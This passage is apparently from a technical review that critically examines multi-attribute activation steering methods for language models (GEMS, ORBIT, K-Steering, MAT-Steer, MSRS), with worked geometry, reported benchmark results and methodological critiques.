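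The blend follows a bell curve centred on layer 14:

E = exp(−(layer − 14)² / 18)

From layer 16 onwards, the method also shrinks the attribute weights by multiplying them by cos(90° × (layer − 15) / 6). The table shows the result.

| Layer | E | Factor on the weights | Turn of the attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.1° |
| 12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 6.9° |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.6° |
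| 16 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.7° |
| 18 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 2.5° |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.3° |

At its strongest, GEMS moves the attention output sideways by 15% of its length. If the attention outputs were equally long at all twelve layers and every push pointed the same way, the pushes would add up to roughly the length of one attention output.

The turns are so small that fixing the length makes little difference. Adding the same push without restoring the length would make the attention output only 1.1% longer at layer 14, and the final rescaling in step 6 never corrects the length by more than 0.3%. If GEMS keeps the model stable, this is more likely because the push is small and proportional to the attention output. Plain addition at a strength of 0.5, by contrast, adds a fixed amount regardless of what the model computes at that layer. Deng reports no run that keeps the small, proportional push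 and drops only the fixed length.

In this model, "attention output" includes the output of blocks that don't use ordinary attention. Qwen, the model's developer, describes a repeating pattern in the model card of three layers with Gated DeltaNet followed by one with ordinary attention. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Only three of the twelve steered layers (11, 15 and 19) have ordinary attention, and layer 14, where the intervention peaks, uses Gated DeltaNet. The main results therefore come mostly from changing the output of Gated DeltaNet blocks, which play the same role in the layer as ordinary attention.

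### Spreading the push over layers

The bell-shaped schedule predates GEMS. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) used one to add an honesty vector to the residual stream, and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The schedule raised the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20.8 to 38.0, and it beat steering at a single layer in six of seven models. The exception was Mistral-7B, where the best single layer scored 40.7 and the schedule 32.9.

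In two of the models, they also compared schedules with the same total strength. The bell curve did better than an even spread over all layers, a random spread, and an even spread over a band around the best layer. This is fair evidence that the shape of the schedule matters, although they tuned the curve's centre and width on a quarter of the benchmark and reported scores on all of it. They also tested only one attribute at a time.

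In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) weighted the layers differently and found a smaller advantage. On two Qwen models with fewer than a billion parameters, spreading a persona vector across layers shortened the answers by 18.6 characters more than adding it at one layer.

Deng's comparison sets E to 1 at every steered layer. This makes the total push at least 50% larger, so any difference could come from the strength rather than the shape of the schedule.

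### The weights do not set the emphasis

A user who chooses weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 would expect the first attribute to come through three times as strongly as the third. But the weights apply to the orthogonal directions, and the attributes correspond to the original steering vectors, which overlap. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, about the average for Deng's vectors, and the overlap with the attention output is negligible, the earlier Gram-Schmidt example gives

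v₁ = e₁

v₂ = 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂

v₃ = 0.8e₁ + 0.27e₂ + 0.54e₃

The push 0.12e₁ + 0.08e₂ + 0.04e₃ then has an overlap of 0.12 with v₁, 0.14 with v₂ and 0.14 with v₃, so the attribute with the largest weight gets the weakest push. The three overlaps are similar because the push points mostly along the direction the vectors share, and its cosine with their plain average is 0.96.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) corrects this problem without training. The correction uses a matrix G of the steering vectors' pairwise dot products. If w is the list of weights the user requests, adding the original vectors with those weights gives overlaps of Gw instead of w. Using the weights G⁻¹w gives the requested overlaps, because G(G⁻¹w) = w. The table applies this to Deng's weights, with all cosines again set to 0.8.

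| Method | Overlap with v₁ | Overlap with v₂ | Overlap with v₃ | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors, weights as requested | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Orthogonal directions, as in GEMS | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.150 |
| Original vectors, corrected weights | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.153 |

The correction produces the requested emphasis with a push about as long as that of GEMS. The corrected weights are 0.23, 0.03 and −0.17, so the method subtracts the third vector even though the user asked for some of that attribute. The subtraction is necessary because a push of 0.12 along v₁ is already a push of about 0.10 along v₃, more than the requested 0.04. The result is geometrically exact, but a user who wants all three attributes to be noticeable might not want to work against whatever distinguishes the third from the others.

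Pan and colleagues tested the correction with four values that an answer about climate change might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards one value at a time, without fixing the activation's length. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that emphasised a given value more. With plain addition, the steered answer won 55.2% of the comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other three. With the correction, these figures were 56.8% and 42.9%.

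The gap between the target and the other values grew from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly because the other values received less emphasis. The gap was 23.2 points for social justice but only 2.7 for future generations, where the steered answer won less than half of the comparisons even on the target value. On a larger Llama model, the correction widened the gap from 1.0 to 3.4 points. On the smaller model, a plain instruction to emphasise the value did about as well as the corrected steering, with a gap of 16.9 points. Combining the two gave a gap of 27.7 points.

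The advantage persisted with larger sets of values. With eight or ten values, plain addition raised the other values about 3.5 points more than the target. The corrected version still raised the target more than the others, by 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 points with ten.

### Whether each attribute comes through

Deng measured whether the three attributes persist through the later layers and affect word choice. The tests used 50 variants of the memo prompt, with vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism, and 50 variants of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. The trolley vectors represent utilitarian calculation, the sacrifice of a part for the whole, and procedural justice.

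The alignment test measures how much steering raises the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the residual stream after the last steered layer. For the more indirect vocabulary test, Deng steered with one attribute at a time on three prompts and noted the 50 tokens whose raw scores rose most. Deng then steered with all three attributes at once and counted the prompts on which the probability of those tokens rose. As a control, Deng ran the same procedure with three sets of random vectors.

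| Attribute and weight | Rise in cosine, layer 22 | Rise in cosine, layer 30 | Prompts with a vocabulary rise | Same, random vectors | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian calculation, 0.12 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 88% | 10–76% | +0.0016 |
| Sacrifice of a part, 0.08 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 88% | 34–40% | −0.0001 |
| Procedural justice, 0.04 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 80% | 18–60% | +0.0046 |
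| Empathy, 0.12 | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% | 42–64% | −0.0003 |
| Accountability, 0.08 | 0.121 | 0.095 | 78% | 48–54% | +0.0002 |
| Minimalism, 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 70% | 44–76% | +0.0001 |

The cosine rose for all three attributes in at least 48 of the 50 variants of each prompt, so some of the combined push survives. But the original vectors overlap so much that a push along their shared component alone would raise all three cosines. Deng acknowledges this problem when introducing the projection test. The order of the rises also fits the arithmetic above better than it fits the weights. On the trolley prompts, the attribute with the largest weight had the smallest rise at both layers. On the memo prompts, accountability rose more than empathy, even though empathy had the larger weight.

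The vocabulary test provides some evidence that the content of the vectors matters. For four of the six attributes, the probability rose on a larger share of prompts than with any of the random vectors. For empathy and minimalism, the share was within the random vectors' range. The average probability went down for empathy and the sacrifice of a part. For the sacrifice of a part, the probability rose on 88% of the prompts, so a few large drops must have outweighed many small increases.

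Deng's significance tests treat the 50 prompts as independent, but the results for random vectors suggest that they are not. If random vectors had no consistent effect, about one of their 18 results should differ significantly from 50%. Deng counts four, and a two-sided binomial test on the published numbers gives six. One random vector increased utilitarian vocabulary on 5 of the 50 prompts, and another did so on 38. A single vector evidently tends to push similar prompts the same way, so three random sets are too few to establish a baseline.

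The vocabulary test has the same weakness as the alignment test. Deng chose each attribute's tokens by steering with that attribute's full vector, including the shared component, so steering along the shared component alone could make all three sets of tokens more likely. A better control would be to steer along the average of the three vectors.

### What orthogonalisation changes

The projection test is meant to separate the shared component from the rest. Deng ran the model over 20 Wikipedia passages with and without steering and took the difference between the two residual streams at several later layers. At each of these layers, Deng then measured how much this difference overlapped with three orthogonal directions, obtained by applying Gram-Schmidt to that layer's steering vectors. The first direction is the empathy vector, including the shared component. The second and third represent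 what accountability and minimalism add to it.

| Layer | GEMS: first | GEMS: second | GEMS: third | Not orthogonalised: first | Not orthogonalised: second | Not orthogonalised: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 26 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Deng concludes that without orthogonalisation the shared component absorbs the weaker attributes, but the third component hardly changes in absolute terms, and at layer 30 it is slightly larger without orthogonalisation. Orthogonalisation makes the three components more balanced largely by shrinking the first, which is the largest. At layer 22, the first falls from 1.31 to 0.72 and the second rises from 0.29 to 0.41.

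Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. With cosines of 0.8, adding the original vectors should make the first component 1.8 times as large as in GEMS and the second 27% smaller. At layer 22, the measured values were 1.8 times and 29%. The third component should be 46% smaller without orthogonalisation, but it is only 10% smaller. Something else must contribute to it, perhaps a response of later layers to any disturbance. The projection test did not include a run with random vectors, which could have tested this.

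The balance among the components also drifts from the chosen 3:2:1 weights. With GEMS, the measured ratio is 2.4:1.4:1 at layer 22. By layer 30, the third component is as large as the second.

All of these changes are small. At layer 22, the three GEMS components together displace the stream by 0.88, about 3% of its norm of 27.5 in Deng's unsteered run on the memo prompt. By the earlier estimate, plain addition at a strength of 0.5 could displace it by as much as 18, so comparing the two methods means comparing a weak intervention with a very strong one.

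Differences in strength may also explain another of Deng's findings. At layer 17, the drop in cosine similarity with the unsteered stream was 2.3 times as large without orthogonalisation as with GEMS. Deng attributes the larger drop to interference between the attributes, but the push is also 50% longer without orthogonalisation. For small turns, the drop grows with the square of the push's length, so the extra length alone would make the drop about 2.3 times as large.

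### Reading the outputs

Deng also published samples of steered text, adding the attributes one at a time. In the chief executive's memo, the text from the unsteered base version of Qwen3.5-4B attributed the closure to limited funding. With all three attributes, the memo said that the team had missed critical deadlines and shown incompetence, and that the project had produced nothing real. The steered text is blunter and more self-critical, and it stays fluent, but it has little discernible empathy. However, the prompt already calls for "a direct and factual account" and for the writer's own role, so it invites accountability and plain speech even without steering.

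Other samples are less clear. In a public announcement about closing a community service, steering towards empathy alone led the model to present the closure as resistance to powerful outside interests. With all three attributes, it blamed a lack of funding, much as it had without steering, and added an apology. Deng describes this version as accountable and empathetic. On the trolley problem, steering towards utilitarian calculation produced more quantitative language, but the model wrongly wrote that pulling the lever reduces the deaths from five to four, rather than to one.

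Deng also sees signs of the attributes in the steered model's answers to mathematics problems, which it could still solve. One answer added a step to check the result, which Deng attributes to accountability. Another calculated a salary in three steps instead of four, which Deng attributes to minimalism. These are individual examples, and Deng doesn't report how often steering produced such differences or the opposite ones.

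Removing parts of the method made the style drift. Without orthogonalisation, the memo continued under headings such as "Metaphysical Exploration", and the trolley answer filled with systems jargon. With E set to 1 throughout, both texts moved towards grand abstractions. Deng interprets the first drift as one attribute overwhelming the others and the second as a boundary effect between layers. However, both modifications also make the total push about 50% larger or more, and the statements used to derive the vectors are abstract and grandiose, so a stronger push alone might produce the same drift.

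### Transfer to other models

Deng tested whether GEMS works on other models by applying the same weights to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3.6-27B-Instruct and Gemma-4-31B-Instruct. Deng says the layers were scaled in proportion to each model's depth and not tuned, but the published settings do not follow that rule.

| Model | Layers in the model | Steered layers | Peak layer | Peak as a share of depth |
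|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 9–20 | 14 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12–23 | 19 | 68% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 34–50 | 40 | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 40–55 | 48 | 80% |

A proportional peak for Gemma would be at layer 26 instead of 48. Deng does not explain why the intervention comes so much later in the other three models.

All three models still wrote fluent text, and Deng judged the effects by reading it. The two larger models wrote memos in which the chief executive took the blame and praised the team. In the Gemma memo, the executive admitted ignoring warnings about burnout. In the Qwen memo, the executive accepted full responsibility and then set out a detailed plan for winding down the project, in dense management language that was a poor match for the minimalism attribute.

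The effect on Llama was slight. Its memo changed mainly in a few phrases, such as "progress and financials" in place of "progress and budget". On the trolley problem, the steered model declined to choose. Deng is inconsistent about the unsteered model, saying in one place that it answered "Pull the lever" and in another that it also refused.

No one rated these texts blind, and no judge model scored the attributes separately. The samples show that a small rotation of the attention output can change what several models write without garbling it, but they give little indication of whether the change came from three distinct attributes or one shared tone.

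## Rotating an activation towards several attributes at once

GEMS turns every attention output slightly, whether or not the token already expresses the attributes. ORBIT, which Ghasemi and colleagues published in June 2026, makes much larger turns, but only when an activation points away from at least one of the attributes. It changes only the part of the activation that lies in a small subspace associated with the attributes. Like GEMS, it requires no training.

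### The algorithm

ORBIT works on the normalised copies of the residual stream that enter each attention and MLP block, as Angular Steering does. Before generation, it prepares a subspace for each of these points:

1. For each attribute, compute a steering vector v as the average difference between paired activations. The unit vector in its direction, b, is the attribute's first axis.
2. Find the direction along which the individual differences vary most, and make it orthogonal to b with a Gram-Schmidt step. This second axis completes a plane for the attribute.
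3. Put the axes of all the attributes side by side in one matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix. It yields orthogonal unit vectors that span the same subspace as the axes, normally six of them for three attributes. These are the columns of E.

During generation, ORBIT takes the newest token's activation h at each point and changes it as follows:

1. Calculate its overlap with each attribute's first axis: s_k = h · b_k.
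2. Calculate a gate for each attribute: g_k = max(0, −s_k). The gate is zero unless the activation opposes the attribute.
3. Add up the first axes, weighted by their gates: r = g₁b₁ + g₂b₂ + … If every gate is zero, leave the token alone. Otherwise, scale r to length 1 to get the target direction t.
4. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace, h_in = EEᵀh, and the rest, h_out = h − h_in.
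5. Point the inside part along the target without changing its length: h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_out.

Since t also lies inside the subspace, h′ has the same length as h. Reversing an attribute's first axis suppresses the attribute instead of strengthening it. E only separates the part inside the subspace from the rest, so Gram-Schmidt in any order would work as well as singular value decomposition.

### A worked example

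Suppose two attributes have orthogonal planes, and a token's activation has overlaps of −3 and −1 with their first axes and 0 with their second axes. The gates are 3 and 1, so r is (3, 1), which has length √10 ≈ 3.16. The inside part of the activation, (−3, −1), has the same length. Rotating it to point along r gives (3, 1), so the token now expresses both attributes instead of opposing both.

ORBIT also moves anything along the second axes into the attributes. If the same token had coordinates of 5 and 1 on those axes, its inside part would have length √(9 + 1 + 25 + 1) = 6. ORBIT would set the second-axis coordinates to zero and raise the first two coordinates to 5.69 and 1.90. The exact choice of second axis seems to matter little. When Ghasemi and colleagues estimated it from 10 pairs of activations instead of 150, the score for pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B changed only from 3.72 to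 3.68 out of 10.

The result is less intuitive when a token opposes one attribute and already expresses the other. The table follows the published pseudocode and again assumes that the activation has no component along the second axes.

| Overlaps before | Gates | Overlaps after |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1) | 3 and 1 | (3, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | 3 and 0 | (3.16, 0) |
| (−0.01, 3) | 0.01 and 0 | (3.00, 0) |
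| (0.01, 3) | 0 and 0 | (0.01, 3) |

In the second row, the only active gate belongs to the first attribute, so the whole inside part turns towards that attribute. This erases the second attribute, although the user asked for both.

Ghasemi and colleagues describe this case in two ways. Their overview and a figure caption suggest that ORBIT falls back to the plane of the one active attribute, which would turn (−3, 1) into (3, 1) and leave the second attribute intact. But the equations in the main text and the pseudocode use the full subspace, which would give (3.16, 0), and in the cost analysis the subspace is computed once per set of attributes. The second result is more likely, although the pseudocode is not fully reliable because its boost step omits the sign needed to suppress an attribute. Because ORBIT edits copies of the stream and not the stream itself, the second attribute can be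 erased again at the next block.

With this gate, even slight opposition to an attribute triggers a complete turn, as the last two rows of the table show, because step 3 discards the length of r. Ghasemi and colleagues say that ORBIT steers a token more strongly the more it opposes an attribute, but this is true only of the balance between attributes. An overlap of zero also doesn't always separate texts that show an attribute from texts that lack it. If both kinds have positive overlaps at some layer, ORBIT leaves them all unchanged there.

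### Attributes that oppose each other

The orthogonal basis does not remove interference between attributes, because the target is still a weighted sum of the original, overlapping directions. For example, take first axes for "concise" and "expert" with the cosine of −0.45 given earlier for these tones. If a token has overlaps of −3 with "concise" and −1 with "expert", then

r = 3b₁ + b₂

r · b₁ = 3 − 0.45 = 2.55

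r · b₂ = 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35

The target points away from "expert". If the inside part lies in the plane of these two axes, its length is 3.99, and the new overlaps are 3.77 and −0.52. The token's activation still points away from "expert", but less than before. Pan and colleagues correct the weights in plain addition, and the same correction could help here.

### The optional boost

A rotation can only redirect what is already inside the subspace. If that part is short, even a complete turn changes little. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds a further push after the rotation:

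h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_out + α(g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …)

Ghasemi and colleagues define δ_k as the average difference between activations with and without the attribute, projected onto the attribute's plane. That average difference is the steering vector v_k, which already lies along the plane's first axis, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The boost is therefore activation addition with a gate. They tune the boost's strength α separately for each combination of attributes.

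The boost does not preserve the activation's norm exactly, though the change can be small. Suppose the rotation has produced (3, 1), the part outside the subspace has length 12, both steering vectors have length 2, and α is 0.1. With gates of 3 and 1, the boost adds (0.6, 0.2), which gives (3.6, 1.2). The part inside the subspace grows by 20%, but the whole activation grows by only 1.4%.

### K-Steering, the trained alternative

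Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with summed steering vectors and with K-Steering, a method from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognise all the attributes from a model's activations. The network gives each attribute a raw score, or logit. To steer, the method calculates how the activation would have to change to raise the average logit of the target attributes, and moves it in that direction:

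a′ = a − α∇L(a)

Here L is the average logit of the attributes to avoid minus the average logit of the target attributes, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which L increases fastest. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and K-Steering would amount to adding a fixed vector. With a non-linear classifier, the added vector depends on the activation, so it can account for interactions between attributes. The user can choose any combination of the attributes the classifier was trained on, but adding a new attribute requires retraining the classifier.

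In the original tests, K-Steering mostly did better than averaged steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues measured how much each method raised the probability of the target tones, according to a second classifier on the model's final layer. For single tones, K-Steering raised it by 0.17 to 0.46 across three models, and steering vectors by 0.11 to 0.24. For three tones, K-Steering raised it by only 0.07 to 0.09, and steering vectors by 0.00 to 0.04. The second classifier had the same design as the one used for steering, which may have favoured K-Steering. A language model also compared the texts for the combinations where the two methods differed most, and rated K-Steering better in 10 of 15 cases.

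### Results on tones and traits

The comparison used two benchmarks. ToneBank, which Oozeer and colleagues created, has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in various tones. Ghasemi and colleagues steered towards five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. Their benchmark, TraitFactory, has 1,077 questions and covers 13 personality traits, of which the main tests used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. Within each set of five, they tested each attribute alone and every pair and triple. The table gives the average attribute scores, which GPT-4o-mini assigned on a scale of 0 to 10.

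| Model and benchmark | Attributes | Unsteered | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToneBank | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TraitFactory | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToneBank | 1 | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
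| | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| | 3 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TraitFactory | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 | 1.45 | 3.48 |
| | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToneBank | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TraitFactory | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
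| | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

ORBIT scored highest in 16 of the 18 settings. Its best results were on traits. For pairs of traits on Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 4.03, compared with 2.50 for summed vectors and 1.76 without steering, though 4.03 is still a modest score. On 15 pairs drawn at random from all 13 traits, ORBIT scored 4.67 and summed vectors 3.51, so its advantage extends beyond the five main traits.

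Scores are only comparable within a row, because the judge's ratings seem to depend on how many attributes it rates at once. Each tone appears in the same number of pairs and triples, so the unsteered average should be the same for one, two or three tones, but it rises from 3.80 to 5.22 on Llama-3.2-3B. In one published example, the same unsteered answer about sustainable living scored 3 for caution when the judge rated caution alone, and 6 when it rated three tones together.

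If ORBIT's advantage comes from combining attributes well, its lead over summed vectors should grow with the number of attributes. On Qwen, the lead grows from 0.59 points with one trait to 1.34 with three, and on Llama-3.1-8B it grows from 0.71 to 1.62. But on Llama-3.2-3B, it is already 1.30 with one trait, where there is nothing to combine, and only 1.42 with three. The lead does not grow with the number of tones, and summed vectors score slightly higher on two of the models when three tones are combined.

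The K-Steering results are weak evidence of how well that method can work. Ghasemi and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Oozeer and colleagues did (128 units per hidden layer instead of 256) and trained it for 5 passes through the data instead of 30. They also searched for strengths only up to 32, while the original search typically went up to 1,024. On Qwen, K-Steering barely changed the attribute or coherence scores, which suggests that the search for the largest coherent strength reached its upper limit before the method had much effect. The weaker classifier may also have contributed, since Oozeer and colleagues note that most of the best strengths are far below 1,024. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning counteracts steering towards undesirable traits, but this would not explain why the scores for harmless tones changed just as little.

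### Whether every attribute improves

An average score can hide a failure if one attribute rises a lot and another falls. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore define geometric gain. If Δ_k is the change in attribute k's score compared with the unsteered model, then

geometric gain = ±(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The sign is positive only if every attribute improves. Changes of 2 and 0.5 give a gain of 1, while changes of 2 and −0.5 give −1. When the gain is negative, a larger improvement in one attribute can lower it further. Changes of 8 and −0.5 give −2, for example, even though the second attribute fell by the same amount as before. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each change to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

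The table also gives the share of targeted attributes that scored higher with ORBIT than without steering.

| Model and benchmark | Gain, pairs: summed | Gain, pairs: ORBIT | Gain, triples: summed | Gain, triples: ORBIT | Share improved by ORBIT, pairs | Share improved by ORBIT, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToneBank | 0.44 | 0.81 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 55% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TraitFactory | 0.49 | 2.32 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 81% | 70% |
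| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToneBank | 1.18 | 1.42 | −0.02 | 0.59 | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TraitFactory | 0.23 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 61% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToneBank | 0.26 | 0.92 | −0.07 | 0.24 | 53% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TraitFactory | 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 78% | 72% |

ORBIT's average gain is positive in every setting, but a positive average can include many failures. When three tones were targeted, on every model fewer than half of the targeted attributes improved. The averages therefore don't show that all the targeted attributes improve together, although Ghasemi and colleagues take them as confirmation of this. Their "joint success" figure is the share of attributes that improved, with each attribute counted separately, so 81% for pairs guarantees only that both attributes improved in at least 62% of cases.

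The weakest result was a gain of 0.02, for triples of tones on Llama-3.2-3B. The attribute that changed least favourably fell by an average of 0.99 points with both ORBIT and summed vectors. For triples of traits on the same model, it rose by 0.24 with ORBIT and fell by 0.14 with summed vectors. Conflict between tones probably explains part of the difference, since three of the ten tone triples include both concise and expert.

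Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With a single attribute, the rise in the average score, the geometric gain and the improvement in the weakest attribute should all be the same number. For ORBIT on single traits with Llama-3.2-3B, they are 2.56, 4.36 and 2.67. Summed vectors show a similar discrepancy, with a geometric gain of 2.30 but a rise in score of 1.26. The gains are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging the size of an improvement.

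Ghasemi and colleagues also combined four and five tones on Llama-3.1-8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, while summed vectors scored 4.64 and 4.58. They report no unsteered scores for these tests, but the unsteered model scored 5.16 on triples of the same tones, so it is unclear whether steering by any method improved the score.

### Suppression and sample answers

ORBIT can raise one attribute while lowering another. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards a casual tone and away from an expert one, the casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell by about ten points. This was a favourable test because casual writing tends to sound less expert anyway.

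The sample answers suggest that some high scores reflect surface features of the text. On a question about sustainable living, steering towards caution raised the score from 3 to 8, but the steered answer was cautious mainly in its wording, with "consider" or "be mindful" in ten of its eleven tips. It also recommended an unexplained "doughnut" approach to food waste. Steering towards a casual and empathetic tone on the same question produced a warmer answer, which scored 8 and 9 on those attributes. Two of its seven tips, to choose kindness and to take care of one's body, had little to do with sustainability.

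### How much the joint rotation contributes

To test whether the shared subspace matters, Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with the six simple combinations of separate rotations that had barely changed sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B. ORBIT raised sycophancy to 3.44 and empathy to 8.75, while no simple combination exceeded 2.00 for sycophancy or 7.56 for empathy. They conclude that preserving the norm keeps the text coherent and that using a joint subspace improves both attributes.

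The first half of this conclusion is plausible, and the test shows that keeping the length fixed is not enough to combine attributes. The two combinations that apply full rotations in sequence keep the length exactly, but they did no better on sycophancy than the rest. The evidence for the joint subspace is much weaker, because ORBIT used the boost in this test and the simple combinations, as described, did not. If two attributes have orthogonal planes, separate rotations also turn (−3, −1) into (3, 1), so a joint rotation adds little.

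The boost may account for most of ORBIT's steering effect. In a separate test on pairs of traits in Qwen, ORBIT scored 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost, compared with 2.13 for no steering (summed vectors at strength zero). The boost therefore supplied nearly four fifths of the improvement. The main results probably include it too, since ORBIT scores 3.44 there for the same setting. Applying the gated boost alone at the same points in the model would test the joint rotation directly, but Ghasemi and colleagues report no such run.

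The difference was much smaller for a second pair of attributes, "concise" and "expert", which have opposing vectors. ORBIT's average score was 7.03, compared with 6.91 for averaging the effects of two separate rotations and 6.63 for the unsteered model. All the scores in both tests are multiples of 1/16, so each average probably comes from 16 answers. If so, ORBIT's advantage over the averaged rotations is four rating points in total for concision and none for expertise. The averaged rotations also improved both attributes, which does not fit the claim that only a joint subspace can do so.

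### Comparisons with trained methods

ORBIT also outperformed MAT-Steer, which learns its steering vectors and gates through training. On Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 3.08 for pairs of traits and 3.46 for triples. MAT-Steer scored 1.51 and 1.78, barely above the unsteered scores of 1.42 and 1.71. Ghasemi and colleagues ran MAT-Steer themselves, so the result depends on how well their training setup suited MAT-Steer.

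Another comparison included MAT-Steer and MSRS, the trained method that gives each attribute its own subspace. It steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and used HelpSteer, a dataset for rating answers on qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Jiang and colleagues, who developed MSRS, had already tested both methods on the same dataset and model. Their results, on a scale of 0 to 4, were as follows.

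| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.33 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3.77 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.84 | 3.63 | 2.29 |
| MSRS | 3.89 | 3.96 | 2.04 |

Both trained methods beat the unsteered model on all three measures, but neither kept that advantage in the rerun by Ghasemi and colleagues. Ghasemi and colleagues ran the trained methods themselves and used GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, whereas Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Either difference could have changed the outcome. HelpSteer is also a poor test of combining attributes, because these qualities are not independent traits that a user might switch on or off. Helpfulness was already 3.76 out of 4 before steering, which left little room for any method to improve it.

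## Where in the network the change is made

GEMS changes the attention output, ORBIT changes the normalised inputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and contrastive activation addition changes the residual stream. The residual stream is still the most common choice. It is accessible at every layer, but changing it affects many later computations at once, which makes the effect less specific (*MetaSteer*, 2026).

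In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published Inference-Time Intervention, an early attempt at a narrower change, to make models more truthful. It shifts the outputs of the attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a single head can move the residual stream in at most 128 of its 4,096 dimensions.

### What each change reaches

The table follows a change at each place through the layer where it happens.

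| Place | What changes first | Input of the same layer's MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | That head's share of the attention output | Changes |
| Attention output | The vector that the layer adds to the stream | Changes |
| Normalised input of the attention block | Which tokens the block attends to and what it reads from them | Changes |
| Normalised input of the MLP block | The MLP block's output | Changes |
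| Full layer output (the stream after both blocks) | The stream | Stays the same |

All five changes reach every later layer because they all end up in the residual stream. A change to a block's normalised input reaches the stream only through that block's output and does not alter what the stream already contains.

For plain addition, the attention output and the full layer output are almost the same place. Let s be the stream after attention. Adding a vector d to the attention output gives

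h_next = s + d + MLP(s + d)

while adding it to the full layer output gives

h_next = s + d + MLP(s)

The only difference is whether the MLP block in that layer responds to d. The location matters much more for rotations, because the same angle moves a long vector further than a short one.

### The claim that GEMS leaves the MLP blocks untouched

Deng argues for changing the attention output because this leaves the MLP pathway, where the model is thought to store facts, "entirely untouched". In the equation behind this claim, the layer's result is the sum of the old residual stream, the modified attention output and an unchanged MLP term.

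That equation would be correct for a parallel layer, such as those in GPT-J, in which both blocks receive the same input. In a sequential layer, the MLP block comes after attention, so GEMS changes its input. Of the places in the table, only the full layer output leaves the MLP block in the same layer unaffected, and all of them affect the MLP blocks in later layers. Deng's own tests check whether the steering signal survives the later MLP blocks, which assumes that it passes through them.

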